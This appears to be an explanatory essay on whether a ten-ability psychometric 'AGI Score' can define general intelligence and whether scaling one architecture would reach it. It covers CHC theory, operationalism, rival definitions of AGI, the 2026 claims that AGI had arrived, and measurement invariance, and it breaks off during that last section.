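# Judging AGI by cognitive-ability scores, and whether scaling one architecture would reach it

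## The ten-ability AGI Score and the two conclusions drawn from it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a machine with roughly the breadth and level of human intellectual ability. The goal is about as old as AI research, but the term is newer. Mark Gubrud offered an early definition in 1997, and the term caught on over the next few years. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell attributes its spread to frustration. Projects such as Deep Blue, the chess program that beat Garry Kasparov, had mastered single tasks, and some researchers wanted a term for the original aim of a broadly capable machine.

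There is no agreed definition of AGI. OpenAI's charter describes it as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, while researchers at Google DeepMind prefer to rank systems by level. In October 2025, a group of 33 researchers proposed a definition that comes with a numerical score. Their paper, *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), defines AGI as any artificial system able to "match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". Versatility means breadth across kinds of thinking, and proficiency means depth in each. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) classes this approach as "psychometric parity" because its standard comes from tests of human cognition.

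Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation, and his co-authors propose an AGI Score from 0% to 100%. The co-authors include the machine-learning researchers Dawn Song and Yoshua Bengio, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and Kevin McGrew, a specialist in human intelligence tests. The group gave a score of 27% to OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, and 57% to its GPT-5, from 2025.

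The definition covers only cognitive ability, so it leaves out motor skills and touch. It also leaves out earnings because, as the authors point out, a narrow technology such as the iPhone can earn billions without being generally intelligent. An AGI is compared with one person, so it does not need to combine the knowledge of every expert alive. That person would have to be very capable, though, since a full score means mastery of everything tested, which a college degree would not guarantee.

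### Where the ten abilities come from

Psychometrics is the branch of psychology that measures mental traits with tests. One of its best-established findings is that people who do well on one sort of cognitive test tend to do well on others. For example, scores on vocabulary, mental rotation and repeating digits backwards are somewhat correlated, even though the skills seem unrelated.

Factor analysis is the statistical method for making sense of this pattern. Researchers give many tests to many people, calculate how strongly each pair of tests correlates, and look for a small number of unobserved dimensions, or factors, that could have produced those correlations. Each test has a loading on each factor, a number that expresses how closely the test tracks it. With a single factor, the expected correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings, so tests with loadings of 0.8 and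 0.5 should correlate at 0.40. If two reading tests correlate more strongly than their product predicts, this suggests that they also share something narrower. Factor analysis depends on differences between people, so it could not detect an ability that everyone had to exactly the same degree, because that ability would produce no correlations.

Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, named after Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll, is a classification of human abilities that psychologists developed largely in this way. The top level is a general ability, g. The second level contains broad abilities, such as reasoning, visual processing and working memory, and the third contains narrow ones, such as induction or the ability to link two unrelated items in memory. *General Ability Level Moderates Cognitive–Achievement Relations for Mathematics* lists about eight broad abilities and more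 than 80 narrow ones, while *The inter-association between face processing, intelligence, and autistic-like nonverbal communication* lists nine and over 100.

In *Carroll's Three-Stratum (3S) Cognitive Ability Theory at 30 Years*, McGrew (2023) finished an analysis that he and Carroll had begun two decades earlier, using the scores of 1,618 people aged 14 to 19 on 46 tests. The final model had one general factor (g) and ten broad ones. Loadings on g ran from 0.25 to 0.86, and about three quarters of the tests loaded on it at 0.50 or above. The general factor was therefore large in this sample, but it did not explain everything that tests of the same broad ability, such as speed, hearing or spatial skill, had in common.

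Cattell, Horn and Carroll, after whom CHC theory is named, never agreed on whether a single general ability, g, belongs at the top of it. Horn thought g was a statistical abstraction with no counterpart in the brain. Carroll believed in g, though he conceded that it might be a "mathematical artifact", and Cattell preferred several general capacities to one. The test author Richard Woodcock proposed the joint name in 1999 so that teams working on two test batteries could talk about their common model. Horn and Carroll both came to regret the impression of unity it gave, and McGrew now recommends speaking of CHC theories in the plural.

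That quarrel weakens the AGI Score less than one might expect, because Hendrycks and colleagues take their domains from the middle level, where the three theorists largely agreed. They also calculate the total by adding up points, without estimating g.

Another criticism is that the theory and its evidence were not independent, because the people who designed one major test battery based it on the theory and then used its results to confirm the theory. McGrew accepts this about the early years but considers the matter settled, since later work has not depended on that battery. He cites an analysis of six batteries, with more than 3,900 people, that supported the theory's classification of 65 of 66 tests. This is decent support for CHC as a description of how people differ. Hendrycks and colleagues have this kind of validation in mind when they call CHC the most empirically validated model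 of human cognition, and all of it comes from studies of people.

### The ten domains and the published scores

Each of the ten ability domains is worth 10 points, so the total is a percentage. On the project page, Hendrycks and colleagues group the domains under four headings: acquired knowledge, perception, central executive and output. The table below gives a sample task and the two models' points for each domain.

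| Ability domain | Sample task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Name the Big Five personality traits | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find a battery's warranty period in a product manual | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematical ability | Work out the chance that an airline has overbooked a flight | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Infer the rule for sorting cards from feedback alone | 0 | 7 |
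| Working memory | Add a number to a short list, then reverse the list | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Answer questions about a short story after 48 hours' worth of other experience | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List as many uses of a pencil as possible in one minute | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Pick the flat pattern that cannot fold into a given cube | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribe speech over background noise | 0 | 6 |
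| Speed | Say as quickly as possible which of two numbers is larger | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5's total is 58% in the first version of the paper and 57% in the later one. The extra point comes from working memory, which the first version's summary lists as 5, although its breakdown of that domain adds up to 4.

Each domain has ten points, split among narrower abilities. On-the-spot reasoning, for instance, has 2 points for deduction, 4 for induction, 2 for theory of mind (working out what other people know or believe), 1 for planning and 1 for adaptation, which includes the card-sorting task. GPT-5 scored 7, with full marks for deduction, theory of mind and planning, half marks for induction and none for adaptation. GPT-4 scored 0 on all five.

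The match with CHC theory is loose in places. Speed combines three of the theory's broad abilities: processing speed, reaction speed and, to a lesser extent, the speed of physical movement, which for an AI is measured by how it handles a virtual mouse. A few tasks have no obvious precedent in human testing. Three of the ten auditory points depend on whether the system's synthesised voice sounds natural and keeps up with a conversation, and Hendrycks and colleagues do not link this to any CHC ability.

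The scores are uneven, or "jagged" in the paper's terminology. GPT-5 has full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, but zero in long-term memory storage. The 30-point gap between the two models is also uneven. Reasoning accounts for 7 points, mathematics and auditory processing for 6 each, reading and writing and visual processing for 4 each, working memory for 2 and general knowledge for 1. Memory storage, memory retrieval and speed did not change, so the rise in the total from 27 to 57 does not reflect improvement in all ten domains.

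### Architecture, training and scaling

GPT-4 and GPT-5 are "generative pre-trained transformers", which are very large mathematical functions. The software splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. Many layers of arithmetic then transform those numbers into a probability for every token that might come next.

The architecture determines which operations make up that arithmetic and which results feed into which. In a transformer, a design that Google researchers introduced in 2017, the central operation is attention. At each layer, attention adds to the numbers for a token a weighted mix of the numbers for the tokens before it, with weights that depend on the text. This lets the numbers for the word "it" late in a paragraph include information from the noun it refers to near the beginning.

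Training sets the values of the plan's huge number of adjustable quantities, called parameters. A program runs the model on a stretch of text, compares the predicted next token with the real one, adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Developers call this stage pre-training. Afterwards they train the model further, for example on people's ratings of its answers. The parameters then usually stay fixed. Whatever a user tells the model sits in its context window, the amount of text it can process at once, and a new session starts without it unless other software has saved a copy and puts it back.

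Scaling means using a larger model, more training data or more computation while keeping the architecture the same. A transformer with twice as many layers is a scaled-up transformer, and so is one trained on twice as much text. Adding a component that rewrote the parameters after each conversation would change the architecture. Connecting the model to a search engine is neither scaling nor an architectural change, because it changes the information available to the model but not the network itself.

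### The two conclusions as arguments

Two conclusions lie close at hand for anyone who reads the scores. One concerns what a full score would mean:

1. An AGI is a machine whose cognitive versatility and proficiency are at least equal to those of a well-educated adult.
2. That versatility and proficiency consist in the ten abilities of the battery, each at the level that earns full marks.
3. A system that scores 100% has all ten abilities at that level, and a system that scores less does not.
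4. Therefore a full score on the battery is what being an AGI consists in.

The phrase "consists in" makes this a strong claim. A positive pregnancy test is very good evidence of pregnancy, but being pregnant does not consist in testing positive, so a test can be mistaken. If being an AGI consists in getting a full score, nobody could sensibly say that a score of 100% was mistaken about whether a system is an AGI. Someone might accept the score as evidence and still reject the conclusion. The argument depends mostly on the second premise, which equates a whole adult mind with the contents of a particular list, and on the third, which takes success at the tasks as proof of the abilities.

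The other conclusion concerns how to get there:

1. The AGI Score rose from 27% to 57% between GPT-4 and GPT-5.
2. The two generations have the same architecture and differ by scale, so scale produced the rise.
3. More scale will go on raising the score until it reaches 100%.
4. Therefore scaling the same architecture will bring a full score.

People who reason this way tend to leave the third premise unstated, though it goes furthest beyond the data in the table. The first premise is a reported measurement. The second is a claim about the history of two products, which could be true, false or partly true. Even if scale did produce all 30 points, concluding that it will produce the remaining 43 would require a further assumption, and ten of those points are in a domain where neither model has scored anything.

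Together, the two arguments imply that scaling alone will produce AGI, but a person can accept either one without the other. Scaling might lead to a full score that doesn't settle whether the system is generally intelligent. Or the battery might define general intelligence well, but a full score might require a new design.

### What the authors themselves claim

Hendrycks and colleagues come close to the first conclusion. They call their paper a definition and write that 100% "signifies AGI". But they treat the tests more loosely than a strict reading of that phrase would allow. The sample tasks are illustrations, a high mark on an existing benchmark is usually necessary for credit but not sufficient, and graders may use better tests as they appear. They also accept that their conception of intelligence is not exhaustive and that other collections of tasks could be reasonable. It seems fairest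 to read them as defining AGI by the abilities and using the tests as the best available way to check for them. On that reading, a grader could mistakenly award 100% to a system that lacks some of the abilities.

They also recommend reporting the cognitive profile (the ten separate scores) beside the AGI Score, because the total can mislead. A system could score 90% overall with 0% in memory storage, and it would then suffer from what they call "amnesia".

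Hendrycks and colleagues do not draw the second conclusion. They come closest in their survey of earlier work, where they cite two 2024 studies, one by Ilić and Gignac and one by Ren and colleagues, which found that the capabilities of AI systems correlate highly with the computation used in pre-training. Those findings compare existing models, and Hendrycks and colleagues do not use them to forecast that more computation will fill every gap in the profile. In their one forecast, they say a full score was unlikely within a year and point to unsolved problems.

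Two of those problems are memory and hallucination, which means confidently stating things that are false. Both models scored zero out of 4 for avoiding hallucinations, a part of the retrieval domain that requires an error rate below 5% on a set of short factual questions, without a search engine. The paper calls long-term memory storage perhaps the most significant bottleneck. Developers often work around it by giving a model a longer context window, so that more of the past fits into each session, but the paper describes this as costly to run and inadequate for work that builds up over days or weeks. It suggests a separate memory module that would keep adjusting the model's weights (its parameters) as new experience came in. Adding this module would change the design, so it would not count as scaling in the usual sense.

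## Deciding whether a test score can define general intelligence

Hendrycks and colleagues write that a score of 100% "signifies AGI". "Signifies" could mean at least four things here, and what we can conclude from a full score depends on which one is right.

### Four things a score can be

People can stipulate what they mean by "AGI" in a contract or report, including by setting a score that a system must reach. Such a definition can be useless or misleading, but it can't be false. OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly considered defining AGI as an AI that can generate $100 billion in profit. *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, a report by the consultancy Forrester, announced that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, met a definition Forrester had published 13 months earlier. Someone could dispute whether Astra meets that definition, but there is little point in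 disputing Forrester's right to use it.

An operational definition goes further, because it takes a concept that people already have and equates it with a measurement. The argument that being an AGI "consists in" getting a full score relies on reading the definition of AGI this way.

A full score can also be a sufficient sign of general intelligence without defining it. Every system that gets a full score would then be an AGI, but an AGI could still fall short of one, and it would make sense to ask why the sign is reliable.

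Lastly, a score can be one piece of evidence, which makes a conclusion more probable without guaranteeing it. Bayes' rule gives the size of the change:

odds of AGI after the test = odds before the test × (chance that an AGI gets a full score ÷ chance that a non-AGI gets one)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system has a 20% chance of being an AGI before the test, or odds of 1 to 4, and that an AGI would get a full score 80% of the time and a non-AGI 4% of the time. A full score is then 20 times as likely from an AGI as from a non-AGI, so it raises the odds to 5 to 1, a probability of 83%. If the developer had trained the system on near copies of the tasks, a non-AGI might get a full score 40% of the time. The same score would then be only twice as likely from an AGI, and would raise the probability to only 33%.

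A full score would be a sufficient sign of AGI only in the extreme case where a non-AGI had no chance of getting one. It would be necessary only if every AGI were certain to get 100%, in which case any lower score would prove that a system is not an AGI.

### Which reading the 2025 paper needs

The paper concludes that a score of 100% would mean AGI, which assumes that a full score is sufficient for general intelligence. It also concludes that GPT-5, at 57%, has a substantial gap left to close, which assumes that a full score, or something near it, is necessary.

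The paper opens by objecting that the criteria for AGI keep shifting as machines master new tasks, so it evidently aims to define an idea that people were already arguing about. Simply stipulating a meaning for AGI would yield both verdicts without further argument, but it would not settle that dispute.

An operational definition would also lead to both verdicts, but it is incompatible with other parts of the paper. Hendrycks and colleagues expect different people to give the same system different scores, and they invite readers to decide whether a grader's judgement is reasonable. If being an AGI meant only getting the score, nothing beyond the scores themselves could make the more reasonable grader right.

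On the remaining, looser reading, the ten abilities define AGI and the tasks are evidence that a system has them. "100% signifies AGI" is then true by definition if 100% means that the system has all ten abilities. If it means only that a grader marked every task as passed, concluding that the system is AGI is an inference that could be wrong.

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap called this kind of definition an explication, meaning the replacement of a vague everyday concept with an exact one that serves the same purpose better. His example was "fish", which once included whales. Zoologists narrowed the concept because doing so let them make more generalizations about animals. An explication can be good or bad, but not simply true or false. It is bad if, for instance, it leaves out too many clear cases or has no use. The ten-ability definition can be criticized on both counts.

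### Intelligence as what the tests test

The idea that a test could define intelligence comes from an old dispute about testing people. In 1922 the journalist Walter Lippmann attacked the intelligence tests that the US Army had given to recruits. In *The Mystery Of The "A" Men*, Lippmann (1922) argued that because the results are numbers, readers easily mistake the test for a measuring tool like a ruler or a pair of scales. He thought intelligence was different from length and weight, which people know how to isolate wherever they occur, whether in soldiers or in bricks.

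A week later, in *The Reliability Of Intelligience Tests*, Lippmann (1922) asked readers to imagine a committee told to design a one-hour test of athletic ability. The test had to suit large numbers of men at once and measure each man's true capacity for his whole athletic career. Lippmann wrote that many well-known intelligence testers claimed to do something at least as ambitious. His committee would have to choose some events and drop others, and a different committee would choose differently. Anyone listing ten abilities has to make a similar choice.

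In *Intelligence as the Tests Test It* (1923), the psychologist Edwin Boring argued that measurable intelligence has to be defined, at the start, as the capacity to do well in an intelligence test. He had evidence for this definition, though people often quote it as a joke or a confession. When a large group takes a test, their scores differ widely. When they repeat it, they cannot change their scores very much, even if they try. When they take another test, the differences between them are roughly the same. The results show something stable, and Boring proposed defining it by the tests until researchers learned more about it.

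The physicist Percy Bridgman turned this attitude into a general doctrine, operationalism, in *The Logic of Modern Physics* (1927). He held that a concept means nothing more than the set of operations by which people apply it. Einstein had impressed him by showing that physicists assumed they knew what it meant for two distant events to happen at the same time, but had never said how to find out whether they did. Bridgman thought that defining concepts by operations would prevent such surprises.

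The standard objection is that every new procedure would then define a new concept. Surveyors measure a field with a tape and astronomers measure the distance to a star with light, so "length" would be two concepts with the same name. Bridgman accepted this, but most philosophers came to see it as a reason to reject the doctrine, because it makes the idea of improving a measurement meaningless. A new thermometer can be better than an old one only if both measure something that neither defines.

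The objection is serious if the AGI Score is read as an operational definition. Hendrycks and colleagues want graders to use the best tests available at the time, and they count this as a strength. On Bridgman's view, each replacement would change what "AGI" means, so scores from 2025 and 2028 would not measure the same thing. Their policy makes sense only if the abilities exist independently of the tests.

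In 2014 the psychologists Han van der Maas, Kees-Jan Kan and Denny Borsboom defended Boring's slogan in *Intelligence Is What the Intelligence Test Measures. Seriously*. They start from the possibility that test scores correlate because different abilities help one another develop in childhood, rather than because one underlying capacity raises all the scores. A larger vocabulary makes reasoning easier, for example, and better reasoning helps a child learn words. General intelligence would then resemble a share index, which sums up many prices without causing any of them. A share index has no hidden "true" value that the published figure might miss, and in that sense intelligence would be what the test measures.

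This is a better defence than Bridgman's, but it doesn't settle which index to use. If a total is only an index, many others are possible, and the reason to prefer one is practical, mainly that it predicts things people care about. IQ scores predict school results, for example. The AGI Score has no such record yet, and the paper that proposes it says it isn't a direct predictor of automation or of AI's spread through the economy. Anyone defending it as an index would have to show what else it predicts.

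### Could there be an AGI without a full score?

The claim that an AGI will score 100% can mean that some AGIs would (the weak form) or that every AGI would (the strong form). The weak form is very likely true, but it is almost no help in judging a system that falls short. Ruling out a system because it lacks an ability requires the strong form.

Human cases count against the strong form. A well-educated deaf adult could lose up to 12 points on the battery, ten for auditory processing and two for auditory working memory. An educated Mandarin speaker who knows no English would also lose points because the sample tasks are specific to English, as acknowledged in the paper. Nobody would conclude that either person lacks general intelligence.

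Memory is a harder case. Surgeons removed parts of both of Henry Molaison's temporal lobes in 1953 to treat his epilepsy, and for the rest of his life he could form almost no new lasting memories of facts or events. He could still hold a conversation and do crosswords, and he did well on ordinary intelligence tests, but he needed other people to look after him. He would have scored close to zero on long-term memory storage, as GPT-4 and GPT-5 do. He counts against the definition if AGI means a mind that can think about anything, because he had one. But if AGI means something that could stand in for a capable adult, which he couldn't, the paper's emphasis on memory seems right.

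A machine might also be built differently from a person. Suppose a system consists of four programs, none of which could hold a conversation alone. When they exchange messages at high speed, the whole system can discuss philosophy, learn a trade and remember last week. A grader who examined one program at a time would fail all four. If one of them only stored and returned memories, a grader might regard it as an outside aid, switch it off and record a zero. Hendrycks and colleagues treat some aids this way, describing search tools and very long context windows as "capability contortions", meaning that a strength in one area covers for a weakness in another. Whether tools and written reasoning should count is a question about scoring, but also a philosophical one, because the grader has to decide where one mind stops before the test begins. Human beings offer little guidance on this, since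 each has a single body.

These cases show that general intelligence doesn't strictly require a full score, but they give much less reason to think that a system scoring 57% has it. The deaf adult loses about 12 points, while GPT-5 lost 43, spread over eight of the ten domains. A shortfall can be strong evidence against general intelligence without being proof, and its size and pattern matter more than its existence.

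### Could a full score go to something that isn't an AGI?

A system might pass every listed task, including inferring the card-sorting rule, recalling a story after two days and planning a trip around fixed dates. It might still be unable to learn an unfamiliar board game or a small shop's stock-keeping routine after a week of patient instruction. Most people would hesitate to call this general intelligence, since coping with things that nobody prepared it for is a large part of what "general" suggests.

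A defender of the definition can reply that the case is impossible as described. On-the-spot reasoning means solving problems that earlier habits don't cover, and memory storage includes learning and keeping new procedures. A system that cannot learn the shop's routine lacks those abilities, however well it did on the sample tasks, so a good grader would not give it the points.

The reply works, but it makes the abilities open-ended. Nobody can test a system on every unfamiliar problem, so testing could not establish that it can solve unfamiliar problems in general. If each ability is instead limited to the listed kinds of task, a grader can verify a full score. But then the system in the example deserves its 100%, and the definition includes a system that shouldn't qualify.

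A full score also might not show that a system can combine its abilities. Ten specialist programs, with a router sending each question to the right one, could perhaps earn full marks and still fail at running a week-long school trip for forty children, which requires reading, planning, talking and remembering together. The paper partly answers this objection by pointing out that the abilities depend on each other and that many of the tasks mix them. Following a film, for example, takes hearing, vision and working memory at once. A set of separate specialists is therefore less likely to earn full marks, but a two-minute mixed task is still much less demanding than running the trip.

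Hendrycks and colleagues generally answer worries of this sort by saying that they have specified tasks rather than a fixed dataset. Developers can train a model on a dataset, or on very similar questions, until the score means little. A task specification is harder to exploit because a grader can reword the questions or invent new ones, and Hendrycks and colleagues recommend doing both. In terms of the earlier calculation, this lowers the chance that a non-AGI gets a full score, which makes a full score better evidence. It does not help with abilities missing from the list, and it leaves much of the decision to the grader.

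Their other answer is that a precise definition is useful. In October 2025 one of the co-authors, Adam Khoja, and Laura Hiscott published *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025), an article about how close AGI was. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had just said that AGI was about a decade away, while Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, had predicted in 2024 that there might be "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" as early as 2026. It is hard to tell how much the two disagree about the pace of research and how much they are forecasting different things. Khoja and Hiscott say that a precise specification makes the two forecasts comparable by giving both men the same target, without claiming that the ten abilities are exactly what either man has in mind.

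This seems to be the best argument for the definition, and it requires only the modest reading. A shared target is useful even if it is slightly in the wrong place, just as the official poverty line is useful to people who would have drawn it elsewhere. But a system that reaches the target may not be generally intelligent by other definitions.

### What rival definitions would say

Other definitions would classify some systems differently. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. A system that cannot hear could meet that definition, while one with all ten abilities could fail it because it lacked the professional know-how that most jobs need. Hendrycks and colleagues use a separate term for that idea, "Replacement AI", which means AI that does almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people. They also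 define "Recursive AI" as AI that could carry out all of AI research and development without human input. They say such milestones may come before or after AGI, so a machine could transform the economy or AI research while still falling short of AGI by their definition.

François Chollet, who created the ARC series of reasoning puzzles, defines intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* applies this to AGI, which the organisation defines as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The system that couldn't learn the shop's routine clearly doesn't meet this definition. The difficulty is deciding what efficiency means. ARC Prize counts the actions a player takes in an unfamiliar game, and on 96% of levels Astra needed fewer than the median person who completed the level. Also counting the text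 a model had processed in training would give a very different figure.

The most exact definition comes from Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who proposed a formula for what they call universal intelligence in 2007:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, and the sum runs over every environment μ that a computer program could simulate. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment, so simpler environments count for more. An environment with a three-bit description has a weight of 1/8, and one with a five-bit description has a weight of 1/32. The formula has no list of abilities for critics to dispute and doesn't refer to human beings. It also has no pass mark, and no program can compute K exactly for every environment, so people can only estimate the total. Bridgman wanted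 concepts to be identical with measuring procedures, but this definition, though precise, has no procedure that anyone could complete.

In a 2025 overview of the field, Michael Timothy Bennett treats intelligence as adaptation and AGI as an artificial scientist. A scientist has to decide which questions are worth asking and which experiments to run, and no list of set tasks tests that directly. Many well-educated adults would not meet his standard, since most of them are not scientists.

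Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks take a generous view, arguing in a 2026 comment in *Nature* that current systems already qualify. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google had said much the same in a 2023 essay with Peter Norvig. He told Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, "We got AGI when we started to have language". He regards generality as separate from level of ability. The first large language models were clumsy but general, because predicting text requires some knowledge of nearly everything people write about, whereas a pocket calculator is superhuman at a narrow task.

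The table applies these definitions to two imaginary systems. One has a full AGI Score but learns unlisted skills far more slowly than people do. The other does most paid work better than people but cannot hear.

| Definition of AGI | Full score, slow to learn anything unlisted | Does most paid work, cannot hear |
|---|---|---|
| Ten abilities (Hendrycks and colleagues) | Yes, if the grading is sound | No |
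| Most economically valuable work (OpenAI's charter) | Only if it can also do the work | Yes |
| Any human skill, learned as efficiently (ARC Prize) | No | No, since some human skills need hearing |
| Reward across all environments (Legg and Hutter) | A number, with no pass mark | A number, with no pass mark |
| Artificial scientist (Bennett) | Only if it can do science | Only if it can do science |
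| Current systems qualify (Chen and colleagues) | Yes | Yes |

One could also doubt that there is any general intelligence to define. On this view, intelligence is the use of information to reach a goal in some environment, so a clever move in basketball is a stupid one if the player is trying to lose. There would then be as many intelligences as there are goals and environments, and "general" intelligence would be either an empty term or a magical ability to solve every problem. Legg and Hutter respond by averaging performance over all environments, but the result depends on how the environments are weighted, and the weights depend on which programming language is used to measure the length of each environment's description. Hendrycks and colleagues could answer more simply that they ask only about the range of things educated people can do, which is real even if its edges are rough. This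 gives the concept content but ties it to humans, and there is no reason to think that the human range is a natural boundary for minds.

### The claims of September 2026

These differences began to matter in practice when executives started announcing that AGI had arrived. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, made that claim in March 2026, but Kahn (2026) noted in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’* that recent research papers contradicted it. Huang was using a low standard. According to R&D World, he had in mind an AI agent that creates a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars. He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building a company like Nvidia at 0%.

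OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he thought the company had reached AGI, but he left readers to decide for themselves (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*). Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* quotes a more tentative prediction he made at the launch, that people would one day date the creation of AGI to about this time, and possibly to this model.

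He said more in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*. OpenAI had once expected a single moment that everyone would recognise as AGI, he said, but that hadn't happened. People have their own definitions, and the idea is "almost this blurry thing". He said the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross most people's threshold. He also called it a detail whether a system remembers by changing its weights or by writing notes to itself. That detail matters a good deal to Hendrycks and colleagues, so the two sides could score the same system's memory differently.

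Huang wrote on X on 6 September that "AGI has arrived," without hedging or defining the term. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) points out that Nvidia had invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February and had sold it the chips that trained Astra. Huang's interest in the claim is a reason to look for evidence elsewhere, though it doesn't make the claim false. OpenAI's official account did not use the term "AGI" at the launch.

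Four days later the AGI Society, a research society, published *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), which said that neither executive had specified a definition, a test or a threshold. The Next Web disagrees about Brockman, and takes him to have used OpenAI's phrase "generally smarter than humans". That is a definition of sorts, but it comes with no test. Because the executives had given no test and the society thinks none is generally accepted, it compared Astra against a long list of tests that researchers have proposed over the years.

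Astra's results were strong but uneven. OpenAI reported 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use. The model scored 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam with tools, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. On ARC-AGI-3 it scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness.

Some of the older proposals had no result for Astra. The society's table lists only evidence from earlier GPT models for Turing's imitation game, in which a machine has to pass for a person in conversation, and for the Lovelace Test, in which it has to produce something its designers cannot explain. Other proposals on the list include Steve Wozniak's coffee test, which requires a machine to make coffee in a stranger's kitchen, and Nils Nilsson's employment test, which requires it to do the jobs that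 people do. Gary Marcus, who co-wrote the ten-ability definition, answered Huang with a test that he and Miles Brundage had devised. It has ten very different tasks, and they would treat success at eight or more as strong evidence of generality, not as a definition of it.

The society also warns against combining the abilities of several systems when judging one of them. At about the same time, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. According to OpenAI, an internal model more capable than Astra generated the proof, and the company then used Astra to formalise and verify it. That work is evidence about OpenAI's research programme, but a claim that Astra is an AGI has to rest on Astra's own abilities.

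ARC Prize, which ran the most impressive of these tests, declined to conclude that Astra was AGI. On its launch page, OpenAI quoted ARC Prize's Greg Kamradt calling Astra the best model they had ever tested. But ARC Prize had said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that even a perfect score would not prove AGI, and it kept to that position. The test's games have fixed rules and definite goals, which the world mostly lacks. Because ARC Prize keeps its definition of AGI separate from its test, it can acknowledge that a model has beaten the test and then design a harder one. The definition has stayed the same and only the evidence has changed, which answers critics who might call this moving the goalposts.

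Other specialists disagreed for different reasons. Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, told Musser that a truly intelligent system would not need to consume the entire internet or use vast computing power on simple queries. Ben Goertzel, another AGI pioneer, had been using Astra and found that it did only what he could do himself, but faster, and he thought it lacked a creative spark. Agüera y Arcas dates AGI to the first models that mastered language, which would make September 2026 several years too late.

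If we drop the term "AGI", we can see how much of this disagreement is about words. Brockman and Agüera y Arcas have little left to argue about, since both accept that Astra does a very wide range of things well. Bach and Brockman may not disagree about the facts either, since Bach cares how much a system had to read and Brockman cares what it can do now. Goertzel's complaint about creativity remains, because it is about what the model can and can't produce. The question of how Astra would do on the ten abilities also remains. The society's summary of what evaluators have tested covers reasoning, computer use, browsing, software engineering, cybersecurity, science and professional work. It does not mention hearing or memory that lasts for days, which together account for twenty points of the AGI Score.

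## Checking that a human test measures the same ability in a machine

If the ten abilities define AGI and the tasks are only evidence of them, someone has to show that the tasks measure those abilities. Psychologists have spent about a century doing this for people, but researchers have only begun to do it for machines. In several experiments, the same test measured different things in people and machines.

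### Why a trivial test is informative about a person

A test score can indicate how well someone will do at other tasks only because performance on the test and on those tasks is correlated. Few people need to repeat a list of numbers backwards, but psychologists test it because people who do it well also tend to do well at other things that use working memory, such as following long instructions or adding up a bill in their heads. Matrix puzzles, which show a grid of patterns with one missing, have just as little practical use, but people who are good at them tend to be good at many kinds of unfamiliar problems.

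In 1955 the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl explained how to justify reading a score this way when nobody can observe the trait directly. Researchers should predict what the trait is related to, then check whether those relations hold. Cronbach and Meehl called this set of relations a nomological network. For example, scores on a working memory test should predict mental arithmetic and drop when people are distracted. The more such predictions hold, the better the test's construct validity, or how well it measures the ability it is said to measure. Predictive validity is the narrower matter of how well a score forecasts later performance, as when an entrance exam forecasts degree results. A test can have predictive validity even if nobody knows what it measures.

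Some tasks in the AGI Score need little evidence that they measure the same ability in machines as in people. Transcribing speech over background noise and finding the warranty period in a manual, for example, are useful in themselves. But sorting cards by an unstated rule, reversing a short list and picking the larger of two numbers matter only as signs of other abilities, and only studies of people show which abilities those are.

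### Measurement invariance

A test can be valid for one group and misleading for another. Before comparing two groups, psychologists check for measurement invariance, which William Meredith defined in 1993. In simplified notation, the condition is:

P(score | ability, group) = P(score | ability)

The left side is the chance that a member of a given group, with a given level of ability, gets a given score. The equation has to hold for every score, level and group. Once we know how able someone is, learning which group they belong to should not change our estimate of their score. The groups can still have different average scores, as long as they differ in ability.

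Suppose the test is to reverse a list of seven digits. A person has to hold the list in mind. A language model still has the digits in its context window while it produces the answer, so it might pass even if it is bad at keeping track of changing information, which is the ability we want to know about. With invented numbers, the chances of passing might be:

| | Person | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Strong working memory | 90% | 95% |
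| Weak working memory | 10% | 80% |

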